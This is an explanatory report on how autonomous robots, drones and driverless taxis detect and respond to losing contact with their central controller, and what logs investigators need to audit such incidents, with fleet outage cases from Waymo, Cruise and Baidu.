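# Explainable control and audit of autonomous robots that lose contact with their central controller

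## Robots, remote controllers and what an audit needs

An autonomous robot moves and works without a person at its controls. Most such robots still depend on a network. Warehouse robots receive their orders over it, driverless taxis can get advice from a person in an office, and some robots send camera images to a data centre because the neural network that interprets them is too big for the on-board computer. The systems and people at the other end of the network are the robot's central controller. Link loss occurs when valid messages from them stop arriving in time, and the robot must then act using only its own hardware and software.

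An investigator, such as a safety engineer or a labour inspector after an injury, may later need to establish what the robot did and why. Losing the link makes this harder because nobody at the central controller could watch the robot during the gap, and the server that normally stores its data received nothing. How much the investigator can recover depends on which parts of the control system ran on the robot, what the robot was using the link for when it was lost, and what data the robot stored.

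### The levels of control

Engineers usually divide a robot's control system into levels that run at different speeds. For scale, a warehouse robot driving at 2 m/s, roughly a slow jog, covers 2 mm in a thousandth of a second.

Motor loops are the lowest level of control. Each one measures a motor's current, speed or position, compares it with a target and corrects the difference, often about 1,000 times a second and sometimes faster. In the two-armed robot described in *AthenaZero* (2026), the motor drives regulate current 16,000 times a second, beneath a loop on the main computer that runs 1,000 times a second.

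Above them, trajectory tracking keeps the robot on a path with a time assigned to each point. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) gives a typical rate of 100 to 1,000 cycles a second and states that this loop does not re-plan. The tracker will therefore follow a path even if it leads into a wall.

Motion planning produces the path, taking obstacles and speed limits into account, and runs more slowly because it has more to compute. On the construction machine in *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026), the upper controller sets a safe speed and steering command four times a second. The lower controller runs at 100 cycles a second, so it holds each command for 25 cycles. At that rate, the warehouse robot would travel half a metre on each command. Lower levels therefore always work from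 slightly old instructions, even when every connection is working, and once a link is lost there is no limit on how old those instructions can get.

Task choice, the top level, determines which order to carry out, which object to pick up or which room to enter. Large neural networks increasingly do this job. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a large-model agent picks motion goals and short chunks of action, while conventional controllers handle stability and high-rate tracking. Figure's *Helix*, a control system for humanoid robots, has an on-board model that interprets scenes and language seven to nine times a second.

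Learned systems sometimes merge the middle levels. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the successor, in which one network turns camera, touch and joint data directly into joint targets 200 times a second and another handles balance 1,000 times a second. The task level above them passes down its goals as latents, which are lists of numbers that do not translate directly into words. An engineer can log all these numbers, but the log would not give a labour inspector a usable explanation.

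Network delay largely determines which levels must run on board. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the median one-way delay between the company's driverless taxis and its operations centres as about 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 for those abroad. A motor loop running 1,000 times a second would complete 150 cycles before one message arrived from a US centre. Motor loops and tracking therefore stay on the robot, and the part of motion planning that avoids obstacles usually does too. Routes and task choice can be handled elsewhere, because a robot can act on one decision for seconds or minutes.

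### Five uses of a link

"The robot lost its connection" can describe very different events, depending on what the connection was for. One radio link often serves several purposes at once.

| Use | What crosses the link | What stops when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Live video out; steering and braking commands in | The driving itself, unless on-board automation can take over |
| Remote assistance | A request out; advice in | Human help with unusual situations |
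| Fleet dispatch | Orders and permission to proceed in; status out | New orders, route changes and traffic coordination |
| Running a model in the cloud | Images out; the next goal in | Progress, once the robot has used up its current goal |
| Uploading logs | Sensor data and event records out | The off-board copy of the record |

The *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) distinguishes remote driving, in which the vehicle is fully under remote control, from remote assistance, in which the vehicle remains responsible for the driving task. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, point out that the standard definition of remote driving, in the SAE J3016 vocabulary for driving automation, does not require the vehicle to have any self-driving ability. If it has none, nothing on board can take over the driving when the link is lost.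 Ordinary driver-assistance features are not enough, because lane-keeping requires a supervising driver and automatic emergency braking only reduces the harm of an imminent collision. A hard stop is also dangerous, because the driver behind cannot see that a radio link has failed.

Some vehicles move between the two arrangements. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey questioned driverless-vehicle companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only offer information or advice. Tesla replied that its operators may take direct control as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and with a cap of 10 mph. An investigator may first have to find out whether the software or a remote operator was driving such a vehicle.

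Remote assistance is designed to tolerate link loss much better. Waymo had about 70 assistance agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43, so agents could not watch every car at once. The vehicle sends a request and an agent replies with advice, which the driving system may reject. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the vehicle resolves the vast majority of requests before the agent answers. Aurora requires that a missing answer, whatever the cause, not affect the truck's safety; the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional, a robotaxi company, wrote that if the connection drops during an assistance session, its vehicles move to or keep a safe position and stop. These are companies' accounts of their own designs, and the letters contain no test results for link loss.

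In warehouses, the most important use is fleet dispatch. The common interface for it is VDA 5050, a voluntary specification from the German automotive and machinery industry associations. The current version is VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026). The fleet manager assigns orders, coordinates traffic, resolves deadlocks, schedules charging and operates doors and lifts. The robot works out its own position, drives, performs its actions and reports its status. Some robots follow routes the fleet manager sets, and others plan their own.

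An order under VDA 5050 is a chain of points (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). The fleet manager releases the first part of the chain, the *base*, for driving. The rest, the *horizon*, is only a plan. A robot that loses its connection keeps its order, drives to the last released node and stops there. The fleet manager cannot change the base after sending it and must assume that the robot has already driven it. A cancel command exists, but it travels over the same unreliable network. For a few seconds after losing its connection, a robot may therefore be driving as the specification intends while the fleet manager cannot cancel its order. VDA also states that the document is not a safety standard, so something else has to protect people in the aisle.

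When a robot relies on a task-level model in the cloud, a poor connection typically stops its progress before it makes the robot unsafe. Liu, Ohsita and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity*, simulated a small wheeled robot in a building with patchy Wi-Fi. A stand-in for the cloud model returned the next waypoint after about six seconds of computing, and the on-board controller handled the motion between waypoints. If the next waypoint had not arrived, the robot held its position. When it requested a new waypoint only after reaching the old one, it reached its final goal in 33 to 42% of runs and spent about three minutes per run waiting, on average. When the planner chose spots with good coverage for sending requests, the success rate rose to between 95 and 100%. The simulated robot had a top speed of 0.22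 m/s. A robot moving at 2 m/s would travel 12 m during the six seconds of computing.

Failed log uploads are easy to neglect because they stop nothing that a bystander could see. Under VDA 5050, a robot reports its state when something relevant changes and otherwise at least every 30 seconds. Delivery is best-effort, so the messaging system does not resend a lost report. Remote assistance leaves evidence at both ends of the link. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the assistance software and ties the session to that person's user ID. May Mobility, another driverless-vehicle operator, writes its agents' proposals into the vehicle's log and records their screens, but does not keep the raw data stream after the session. Investigating an interrupted session requires the records from both ends, plus whatever the vehicle's own recorder stored while the link was down.

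### What counts as an explanation

*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) treats an explanation as an answer to a "why" question and follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in splitting "why" into "how come?" and "what for?". In its example, a man asks a robot for a cold drink and the robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The robot could answer "how come?" with "Your younger brother drank it this morning", or "what for?" with a reply about having a cold drink ready for later.

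They also define an explanation formally. Let π be the robot's plan, and let M be the robot's estimate of how the listener pictures the situation. An explanation is a piece of information ε such that someone who plans from M + ε arrives at π. In the example, M includes the man's belief that there was a cold drink in the refrigerator, ε is what he learns about his brother, and π is the trip to the pantry, which he would have expected if he had known ε.

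This definition does not require ε to have played any part in producing π. If the robot had gone to the pantry because of a fault in its map, the remark about the brother would still meet the condition, provided the man believed it. Such an explanation is *plausible*, whereas a *faithful* explanation reflects the process that actually produced the action. A listener cannot tell the two apart by how convincing they sound. If anything, listeners are more likely to favour the plausible one, because people prefer explanations with fewer causes, as Sakai and Nagai report from cognitive science, and commonly assume that robots do not lie.

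To check faithfulness, an investigator needs a *reason trace*, a time-stamped record of the inputs, rules, goals and alternatives that led to an action. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, sketch a robot that would keep one. All information passes through a single decision-making component, which stores the sensor readings, the beliefs derived from them and the plan those beliefs triggered. In their example, a rover in a nuclear waste store sets out for waypoint B but diverts to C. When asked why, it can cite the stored obstacle reading and the rule against collisions. The paper presents a design with worked examples and acknowledges its main weakness: any part of the robot that runs separately from the central component will be hard to explain. Motor loops and safety scanners often run separately.

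Most robot logs record what happened but little about why. VDA 5050 state messages are a typical example. They show which node the robot last passed, whether it was driving, and whether its safety state or list of errors changed. An investigator can use them to plot the robot's route and often to spot a fault, but generally not to identify the rule that made the robot slow down or the options the planner rejected. Manufacturers could record reasons in the format's free field for additional information, but they are not required to.

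An *audit* is a check of a robot's conduct, and the records of it, against a stated requirement, using evidence that does not depend on trusting the operator. An auditor needs a faithful explanation of that conduct and reason to believe that the record is complete and unaltered, whereas a customer asking why a delivery was late may be content with a plausible explanation.

### A warehouse robot loses its fleet manager

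From here on, this report uses an invented incident as its example. A robot carrying a loaded shelf drives down a warehouse aisle at 2 m/s. Its fleet manager has released the route as far as a junction 12 m ahead. The wireless link fails, and within the same second a worker steps out from between two racks. The robot brakes.

At least three mechanisms could have caused the braking:

- A laser scanner detected the worker, and the safety supervisor, the on-board system that overrides dangerous commands, cut the speed.
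- The watchdog, a timer that triggers a set response when expected messages stop arriving, ran out and ordered a stop.
- The motion planner was slowing for the junction, because no further route had arrived.

A log of speed and position can rule out the planner as the cause of the braking. If the robot brakes at 1 m/s², stopping from 2 m/s takes 2 m, so the planner did not need to slow the robot until it had driven another 10 m, five seconds later. The same log may not distinguish the scanner from the watchdog, since either could have acted within the same second and produced the same curve.

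The difference matters to the next worker. If the scanner caused the stop, the protection worked. If the watchdog caused it, the worker was lucky that the network failed when it did, and the incident is no evidence that the scanner would have reacted in time. The explanation "The robot detected a person and stopped" would be plausible in both cases but faithful only if the scanner caused the stop.

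An investigator would begin with questions that good ordinary logs can answer:

- When did the last valid message from the fleet manager reach the robot, and by whose clock? Under VDA 5050, the message server announces a broken connection by publishing a notice that the robot lodged when it first connected, so the time stamp on that notice is always out of date.
- How long was the watchdog's time limit, and when did it run out?
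- Which nodes had the fleet manager released, and what speed did the order allow?
- When did the worker first appear in the sensor data?
- Did a pause or cancel command arrive late, and did the robot act on it?
- Which software version, map and safety settings was the robot using?

Other questions need a reason trace:

- Which component issued the first braking command, and which input triggered it?
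- Did the planner consider steering around the worker, and what ruled that out?
- Would the robot have braked at the same moment if the link had held?

The investigator also has to ask whether the record covers the whole gap and who could have changed it between the incident and when someone copied it off the robot.

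## How a robot notices a lost link and what it does next

### Detecting silence

A robot can detect a broken link only indirectly, when messages that are due fail to arrive. Central controllers therefore send *heartbeats*, short messages at a fixed rate that show the sender is still running. Each heartbeat restarts the robot's watchdog timer. If the timer reaches its limit (the *timeout*) before the next heartbeat arrives, it triggers a *fallback*, the behaviour a robot switches to when it cannot continue its task normally.

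How long to wait before treating the link as lost depends on the machine. According to MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, which documents a message format for drones, components on a radio link typically send one heartbeat a second and treat the other side as disconnected after four or five missed heartbeats. Cranes get much less time. *Autonomous mobile machines in mines using 5G enabled operational safety principles* (Malm, Pakkala and Heikkilä, 2023) reports that the European standard for crane controls limits an interruption to 500 milliseconds.

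Only a valid message should restart the watchdog. Malm and colleagues list the ways in which a message can go wrong and the checks that catch each fault:

- A *checksum* is a number calculated from the message's contents. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ.
- Identifiers for the sender and receiver expose a message from, or intended for, another machine.
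- A *sequence number* rises by one with each message. If 41 and 42 arrive and then 45, two messages are missing, and a second 42 is a repeat. VDA 5050 messages carry a counter of this kind.
- A *time stamp* lets the receiver reject a message that is too old.
- A *time expectation* is a window within which the next message must arrive. The watchdog enforces it.

All safety communication needs a time expectation, a limit on how long the receiver waits for the next message. Sequence numbers reveal a gap only when a later message arrives. None arrives on a dead link, so the robot needs its own timer to detect the loss.

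The watchdog can also miss faults. Suppose a congested network queues the fleet manager's messages and delivers each one five seconds late, but at the normal rate. The sequence numbers have no gaps and the watchdog restarts on time, but the robot is following old instructions. The time stamps would reveal the delay if the robot's and fleet manager's clocks agree.

Heartbeats sent by a separate program may also continue after the software that makes the robot's decisions has crashed, so a good heartbeat comes from that software itself. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* describes a scheme for the four-legged robot Spot in which a remote program can check in on time and still deny the robot permission to operate. The robot then turns off motor power, as it does after a missed check-in.

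### Choosing the timeout

A short timeout limits how long a robot moves without supervision, but it also stops robots whose links are working. If a controller sends 10 messages a second over a network that loses 1% of them independently, the chance that three particular messages in a row all go missing is 0.01³, or one in a million. The controller sends 864,000 messages a day, so a watchdog that trips after three misses will stop the robot about once a day even though the link is working.

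The chance of five misses in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, and sending ten billion messages takes about 32 years. Waiting an extra 0.2 seconds makes false stops 10,000 times rarer. In a fleet of 100 robots, this reduces them from about 86 a day to one every four months. If the stop cuts power to the motors at once, somebody also has to restart the robot by hand.

This estimate holds only if messages are lost independently. A steel rack that blocks one message will probably still be in the way a tenth of a second later, and a robot may lose many messages in a row while it switches between wireless access points. If the average loss stays at 1% but each lost message has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the three-miss watchdog trips about every 80 seconds and the five-miss watchdog about every five minutes. Waiting for two more misses then reduces false stops only by a factor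 of four.

If the same 1% loss came as a one-second blackout every 100 seconds, both watchdogs would trip in every blackout. The average loss rate is therefore a poor basis for choosing a timeout. Engineers need to know how long the gaps last. They can measure this by driving loaded robots through the actual aisles during busy hours and recording every gap, including those too short to trip the watchdog.

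### How far the robot travels

The distance a robot covers between its last valid message and standstill is

d = v(T + t) + v²/2a

where v is its speed, T the timeout, t the reaction time between the watchdog expiring and the brakes acting, and a the deceleration. The first term is the distance at full speed and the second is the braking distance. For the warehouse robot, let T be 0.5 s, t be 0.1 s and a be 1 m/s². At 2 m/s it covers 1.2 m before it starts to brake and 2 m while braking, or 3.2 m in all. This is the worst case, in which the link fails just after delivering a message. If it fails just before the next one is due, the robot stops 0.2 m sooner, measured from the point of failure.

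Cutting the watchdog timeout to 0.3 s would shorten the stopping distance by 0.4 m, while halving the speed would shorten it by 2.1 m, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If a site needs a shorter stopping distance, lowering the speed limit usually helps more than shortening the timeout.

The formula assumes constant braking, but a heavy load or a slope can change how quickly the robot slows. When the actual speed and load are unknown, Malm and colleagues advise using the longest stopping distance, the one for top speed and full load. They also allow for a person walking towards the machine at 1.6 m/s, who would come about 1 m closer during the robot's 0.6-second delay.

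The watchdog limits how far the robot travels on instructions that nobody can correct any more, so its timeout should depend on what the link carries. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a guide to widely used open-source drone software, warns that the timeout for manual control must be short, since the drone keeps flying on the last known stick position until it expires. A drone that flies its own route can wait much longer. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* gives 60 seconds as the default for one commercial drone. At 15 m/s, a drone would cover 900 m in that time. The watchdog cannot protect a worker who steps out 2 m in front of the robot, because only on-board sensors can react to the worker.

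### The choice of fallback

Once the watchdog timer expires, a robot usually has several fallbacks, but each depends on equipment or information it may lack at that moment.

| Fallback | What it requires | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Working brakes | Traffic behind hits the robot, or it blocks an exit |
| Slow down | On-board obstacle detection | The robot still moves without supervision and may obstruct faster traffic |
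| Hold position | Power and, for a drone, a position estimate | The battery runs down while nothing improves |
| Return | A known home position, a clear route and enough energy | The route has changed since the robot last used it |
| Land | Height control and clear ground | People, water or a road lie below |
| Continue for a limited time | On-board navigation and obstacle detection | The order is out of date |

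Machinery standards distinguish three categories of stop, which Malm and colleagues summarise. Category 0 removes power from the motors immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on, so it needs extra monitoring in case the machine moves again.

A robot that keeps moving after it loses its link needs a firm limit, in distance or in time. Under VDA 5050 the limit is a distance, and the robot may go no further than the last released node. The warehouse robot would need about seven seconds to get there, including braking. Malm and colleagues describe a time limit for mining machines, which may be able to drive safely for a while without communication in certain conditions. The limit is based on a risk assessment that covers how well the machine navigates and detects obstacles and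 whether people use the area. When the time is up, the machine must stop, even if all its sensors are working.

These two designs can conflict. With a 0.5-second watchdog, the warehouse robot stops 8.8 m short of the node that VDA 5050 would let it reach. The site's engineers have to decide which rule takes priority, and an investigator has to know what they decided.

Many designs combine fallbacks in a sequence. In an example for Spot from Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, a robot that receives no check-in records an event after 10 seconds, starts to walk back after 15, shuts off motor power after 25 and turns itself off after 60. Because the robot has only ten seconds to walk back before its motors lose power, this policy would strand it partway on a long route. The example shows how to write a policy and is not a recommended setting. Spot can also operate without such a policy, so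 an investigator cannot assume that one was active.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

When a car loses its connection and brakes on the road, the main danger is that the car behind will hit it. Brettin and colleagues simulated this using drone recordings of cars following one another on a straight city street with a 50 km/h limit. Each suitable frame, about 186,000 in all, served as the starting scene for a simulation in which the leading car lost its connection and braked in a straight line. They varied the following driver's reaction time, after which the driver braked at 3.41 m/s², chosen as a compromise between normal and emergency braking.

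| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions when the leading car brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions when it brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% | 6% |
| 2.0 s | 49% | 19% |
| 2.5 s | 65% | 37% |

With a second driver model, which brakes more gradually, the share of starting scenes that ended in a collision at a reaction time of two seconds rose to 73% and 35%. These shares do not measure how often crashes would happen on the road, because many scenes are successive frames of the same two cars, and the simulation does not model how often connections fail or let the following driver swerve. The longer reaction times also come from sources whose values were meant to cover nearly all drivers, so a typical driver probably belongs nearer the top of the table. The simulation still shows that ordinary following distances leave little room for a hard stop with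 no visible cause.

Gentler braking lowers the risk of being hit from behind but raises the risk of hitting something ahead. From 50 km/h, a car needs about 28 m to stop at the harder rate and 56 m at the gentler one, and a remotely driven car without automation of its own covers that distance with nobody steering. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich proposed a *free corridor*, in which the remote driver sees the path the car would take after a disconnection and must drive so that it always stays clear. Brettin and colleagues object that a long corridor forces the driver to go slowly and may be impossible to keep clear near roadworks or parked cars, while a short one requires almost full braking. A pedestrian can also step into a corridor that was empty when the link failed.

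A stationary vehicle can do harm without a collision. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of driverless vehicles whose stops caused trouble. In Austin, Texas, one vehicle reportedly stopped in the roadway and obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to a fatal shooting. During severe weather in the same city, several vehicles pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. The collection cannot show how common such events are. The reports do not attribute either incident to a lost link, but a vehicle that stops because it has lost its link could end up in the same places.

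Legged robots need power to stay upright, and Boston Dynamics warns that Spot drops if its motors lose power abruptly. The company's *E-Stop Service* therefore offers two settings, one that cuts power at once and one that has the robot try to stop and sit down first. According to the older *Spot User Guide*, Spot sits three seconds after losing the signal and shuts off its motors after eight. The guide also tells people to stay at least 2 m from the bottom of a stairway while the robot is at the top, because a falling Spot can kill. Ideally, a robot that loses contact on stairs would walk to level ground before sitting down.

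A crane's load keeps moving after the crane stops. If a crane travelling at 1 m/s halts instantly with a load on a 10 m rope, the load swings about 1 m forward, far enough to hit somebody standing clear of its planned path. A slower halt reduces the swing but takes the load further. The hoist brake must also hold the weight without power, or a category 0 stop would drop it.

### Allowing remote driving only where the fallback works

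*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) proposes a limit on where remote driving should take place. It builds on terms from automated driving. An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions that engineers designed a driving system to handle, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. A *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip, and a *minimal risk manoeuvre* brings it to that state.

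They start with a driverless car that reaches roadworks outside its design domain and calls a remote driver to take it through. Halfway along, the link fails. The car called for help because it could not handle these conditions, but its own automation is now supposed to make a safe stop in them.

Remote-driving operators currently choose where to operate mainly by network performance. Brettin and colleagues argue that no manufacturer can guarantee a connection, because it depends on masts and network traffic outside the manufacturer's control. They would allow remote driving only where the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without a connection, using an on-board system built for that purpose. Good coverage would still make the service more useful, but the safety argument would no longer depend on it.

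The paper's analysis is conceptual and includes no experiment. It describes the modes a vehicle can be in and the transitions between them, and works out what a disconnection would do in each. A disconnection inside the proposed domain leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre, while one outside it leaves the vehicle in what the paper calls an undefined state, for which nobody has designed a response. A vehicle can also leave the domain unnoticed, for instance if no system monitors one of the conditions that define the boundary.

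One worked example is a motorway with an 80 km/h limit. The vehicle's automation can handle dry weather, remote driving with its fallback system can also handle rain, and neither can handle snow. An authority could then permit the vehicle in summer but not in winter.

The paper's evidence against straight-line braking comes from the earlier simulation. The paper also argues from the definition that a vehicle has to analyse its surroundings and compare the options to minimise risk. A car that brakes without doing this may stop somewhere safe, but so may a car making any other manoeuvre.

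The two papers give good reason not to treat a blind emergency stop as safe on a busy street. They do not show that a dedicated fallback system would cause fewer collisions, because the simulation included neither such a system nor steering. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has a drawback. Their fallback system would count as SAE Level 4, meaning automation that needs no human ready to take over, and companies often turn to remote driving to avoid the difficulties of Level 4. A system that only has to reach a safe stop may be easier to build than one that completes whole trips, but it would still have to interpret the scene at roadworks. One of the four authors works for Vay, a company that develops and operates remotely driven vehicles.

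### Designs for machines that cannot simply stop

A drone cannot park in mid-air, so it needs a lost-link plan before take-off. PX4 lets the operator choose the response and ranks the options by severity: warn, hold, return, land, stop the motors, and terminate the flight, which can release a parachute. By default, most failsafes begin with a hold: a multicopter hovers and a fixed-wing aircraft circles. The hold gives the operator time to notice and intervene, and a longer hold keeps short interruptions from ending a long-range flight.

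If two failures occur together, the drone carries out the more severe response. For example, a drone set to return when it loses manual control and to land when it loses the ground station will land if it loses both. A drone can also depart from the operator's chosen response when that response is unavailable. If the drone loses its position estimate while flying autonomously, the software first attempts a return, which needs a valid global position and a home position. If the drone cannot return, the software tries to land it, which needs a local position estimate. If there is no position estimate at all, the drone descends.

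The feature meant to start the return before the battery runs too low also depends on an estimate, in this case of the remaining flight time. Without that estimate, the feature never triggers and gives no warning. The drone then has only the simpler battery-level failsafe, which ignores the distance home.

Spacecraft have far longer timeouts. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes the command-loss timer on Cassini, NASA's Saturn probe. The timer counted down from a default value, usually several days, and every command from Earth reset it. If it reached zero, the software responded as if an onboard fault were preventing the spacecraft from receiving commands, and began trying possible repairs.

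Cassini first turned off non-essential equipment, pointed its main antenna at the Sun and put its radio into a known state. It then waited 15 hours for engineers to make contact. If no command arrived, it switched to spare radio components, one group at a time, with pauses of five to seven hours. At the end of the list, it changed to its second main computer and started again. Most of Cassini's automatic responses disabled themselves after finishing, to avoid endless loops after a false alarm, but this one repeated until a command got through. The spacecraft then kept its current configuration, which gave engineers a clue to the faulty part.

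The long waits suited the spacecraft because its signals took well over an hour to reach Earth and it had nothing nearby to hit. A warehouse robot could also try its second radio or another access point, but only after it had stopped.

Cassini's designers also made exceptions for critical events that offered only one chance. The fault response had to ensure that these events were completed, even at some risk to the spacecraft. Similarly, if a robot loses contact halfway across a railway line, finishing the crossing may be safer than obeying a general rule to stop.

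Autonomous underwater vehicles cannot treat lost contact as a sign of trouble, because they routinely work without a radio link. Seawater absorbs most radio signals within a short distance, so the vehicles can at best exchange slow acoustic messages while submerged. They typically abort a mission based on conditions they can measure themselves, such as excessive depth, a leak, a low battery or an overrun of the planned mission time. A common response is to release a ballast weight, which lets the vehicle float up even if its motors have failed, and then to transmit its position from the surface. Under sea ice, floating up can trap the vehicle, so a mission there needs a different response, such as returning to open water.

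### What to log at the switch

A robot's switch to its fallback is brief and easy to record. Morgan gives a general requirement from spacecraft design: the stored information must be enough to reconstruct the sequence of automatic responses after a fault. An entry for the warehouse robot could look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Last valid message | Number 48,112, received at 14:03:07.20 |
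| Messages rejected since then | None |
| Watchdog | Limit 0.50 s, expired at 14:03:07.70 |
| State at expiry | 2.0 m/s, 11 m before the last released node |
| Fallback chosen | Controlled stop; braking began at 14:03:07.80 |
| Fallbacks rejected | Continue to the node: site rule forbids driving without a link in shared aisles |
| Settings | Version of the software and of the fallback rules |

The field for rejected messages shows whether the link was silent or delivered late or corrupted data. All times should come from one onboard clock that never jumps, because a correction to the time of day during the gap could make the watchdog appear to expire early or late. The robot should also save the reason for the switch before it carries out any fallback that cuts its power.

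A planner that compares several fallbacks can log each one it rejects and the condition that ruled it out, such as a missing home position. Many robots follow a fixed setting without comparing options, and their logs should record that setting. Listing alternatives that the software never evaluated would make the explanation plausible but not faithful.

PX4 has an option that, when manual control is lost, puts the drone in hold mode as if the user had commanded it, without entering a failsafe state or raising an alarm. The option suits operators who fly several drones from one station and expect such holds. But if the log recorded only mode changes, an investigator could conclude that the pilot had ordered the hold.

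In the warehouse incident, the times in the entry would help to establish who or what stopped the robot. The watchdog could not have caused any braking before 14:03:07.80. If the robot's speed begins to fall at 14:03:07.50, something else acted first, and the investigator should look for a command from the safety supervisor. If it begins to fall at 14:03:07.80, the watchdog is the likely cause, but the scanner may have detected the worker at almost the same moment. Only the safety supervisor's record could show whether the supervisor would have braked the robot anyway.

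## When a whole fleet loses its controller

The robots in a fleet share a central controller, and usually a network, a software version and the staff who rescue stranded robots. A fault in any of these can stop many robots at once, including those with no faults of their own.

Suppose each of 100 robots is out of contact for 0.1% of the time, or about 86 seconds a day. If each robot loses its link independently, for instance by driving behind a rack, three or more robots will be out of contact together for only about 13 seconds a day. If server failures cause the lost contact instead, all 100 robots will be out of contact together for the full 86 seconds. Average connection reliability is the same in both cases, so an operator who tracks only that average will not notice the risk of a mass stop.

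A spare server helps when a disk breaks, but not when engineers install the same faulty update on both machines. Identical software on the robots adds to the problem because all the watchdogs expire at nearly the same time and trigger the same fallback. The server's return can cause a second failure if all 100 robots reconnect and upload their stored data at once. A common precaution is to have each robot wait a random time before reconnecting.

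### Too many requests for help

Remote assistance can fail across a fleet even when every communication link works. The number of staff needed is roughly the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each answer takes. If 500 vehicles each ask for help once every 10 minutes, 50 requests arrive per minute, and answering them requires 25 people if each answer takes 30 seconds. If requests triple, the fleet needs 75 people. If unfamiliar scenes also double the time per answer, it needs 150.

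Even on a normal day the operator needs some spare capacity, because requests do not arrive evenly. With 30 people on duty and requests arriving at random, about a quarter of the requests would have to wait, for six seconds on average. Once the requests triple, 2.5 arrive each second, but the same 30 people can answer only one. If each vehicle stops until it has its answer, the queue grows by about 90 vehicles a minute at first. It levels off only because waiting vehicles send no new requests. By then about 300 of the 500 vehicles are standing still, each for about five minutes.

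Waymo ran into this kind of overload in San Francisco on Saturday, 20 December 2025. A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The blackout caused a spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Fortune describes videos of some cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking and others stopped in the middle. Waymo eventually paused the service, directed the fleet to pull over and returned the cars to their depots in waves.

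The 7,000 crossings show that the software could often handle a dark signal, but Waymo's account omits the number of help requests, the number of stalled cars and the waiting times. Requests at 5% of crossings would have totaled about 350, and requests at half of them about 3,500.

Waymo describes slow answers and does not mention lost links. It was still able to direct its fleet to pull over, which suggests most links were working. But some cars may have lost theirs, since a power cut can also shut down mobile masts.

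An investigator can tell the two problems apart only if the car logs more than its connection status. Heartbeats keep arriving while a car waits for a slow answer, so the watchdog never expires and the car needs a separate timer for each request. The records should show when the car sent the request, when the operations centre acknowledged it, when an agent opened it and when the answer reached the car. A long gap before the acknowledgement suggests a network problem, while a long gap after it suggests a delay in the queue or with the agent.

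Waymo writes that it introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. Its remedy is to send the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. If this reduces requests, it will help more than hiring a few extra agents, because one blackout can affect hundreds of cars within minutes.

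### Lost contact in San Francisco and Wuhan

On the night of 28 June 2022, nearly 60 cars run by Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company, stopped working over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a company server, according to internal messages described in WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). As many as 20 of them blocked part of central San Francisco, some on pedestrian crossings. An eyewitness in the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022) said the blockage lasted about two hours. Cruise used remote assistance and sent staff to recover the cars, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *GM-backed autonomous Cruise robo-taxis report glitch, block traffic for hours*.

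Six weeks earlier, on 18 May, Cruise had lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes. WIRED's reporters also saw internal documentation of that outage. Staff could not see where the cars were, talk to the passengers, or access the system for steering stopped cars to the side of the road.

A Cruise spokesperson said that the cars stuck on 18 May "were able to move over" using fallback systems, but the internal documentation describes cars sitting in the street. Both could be true if the cars stopped first and moved later, or if only some of them moved. WIRED's account does not include each car's stopping times and positions, which would settle the matter, or explain why the server connection failed. The spokesperson did not answer questions about several incidents in which cars had stopped in traffic. *When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive* reports at least four losses of contact from May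 onwards.

California required operators to certify that they had a two-way link between the car and remote staff. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told WIRED that losing the link might therefore violate Cruise's permits. The two state regulators would not say how the outages might affect the permits.

The outage in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026 was larger. At 8:57 p.m., police began receiving reports that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless-taxi service, were blocking roads (Caixin Global, 2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were involved (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Some cars stopped on elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) writes that passengers were inside for up to two hours. Police reported no injuries, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) mentions videos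 of stationary taxis that other vehicles had hit from behind.

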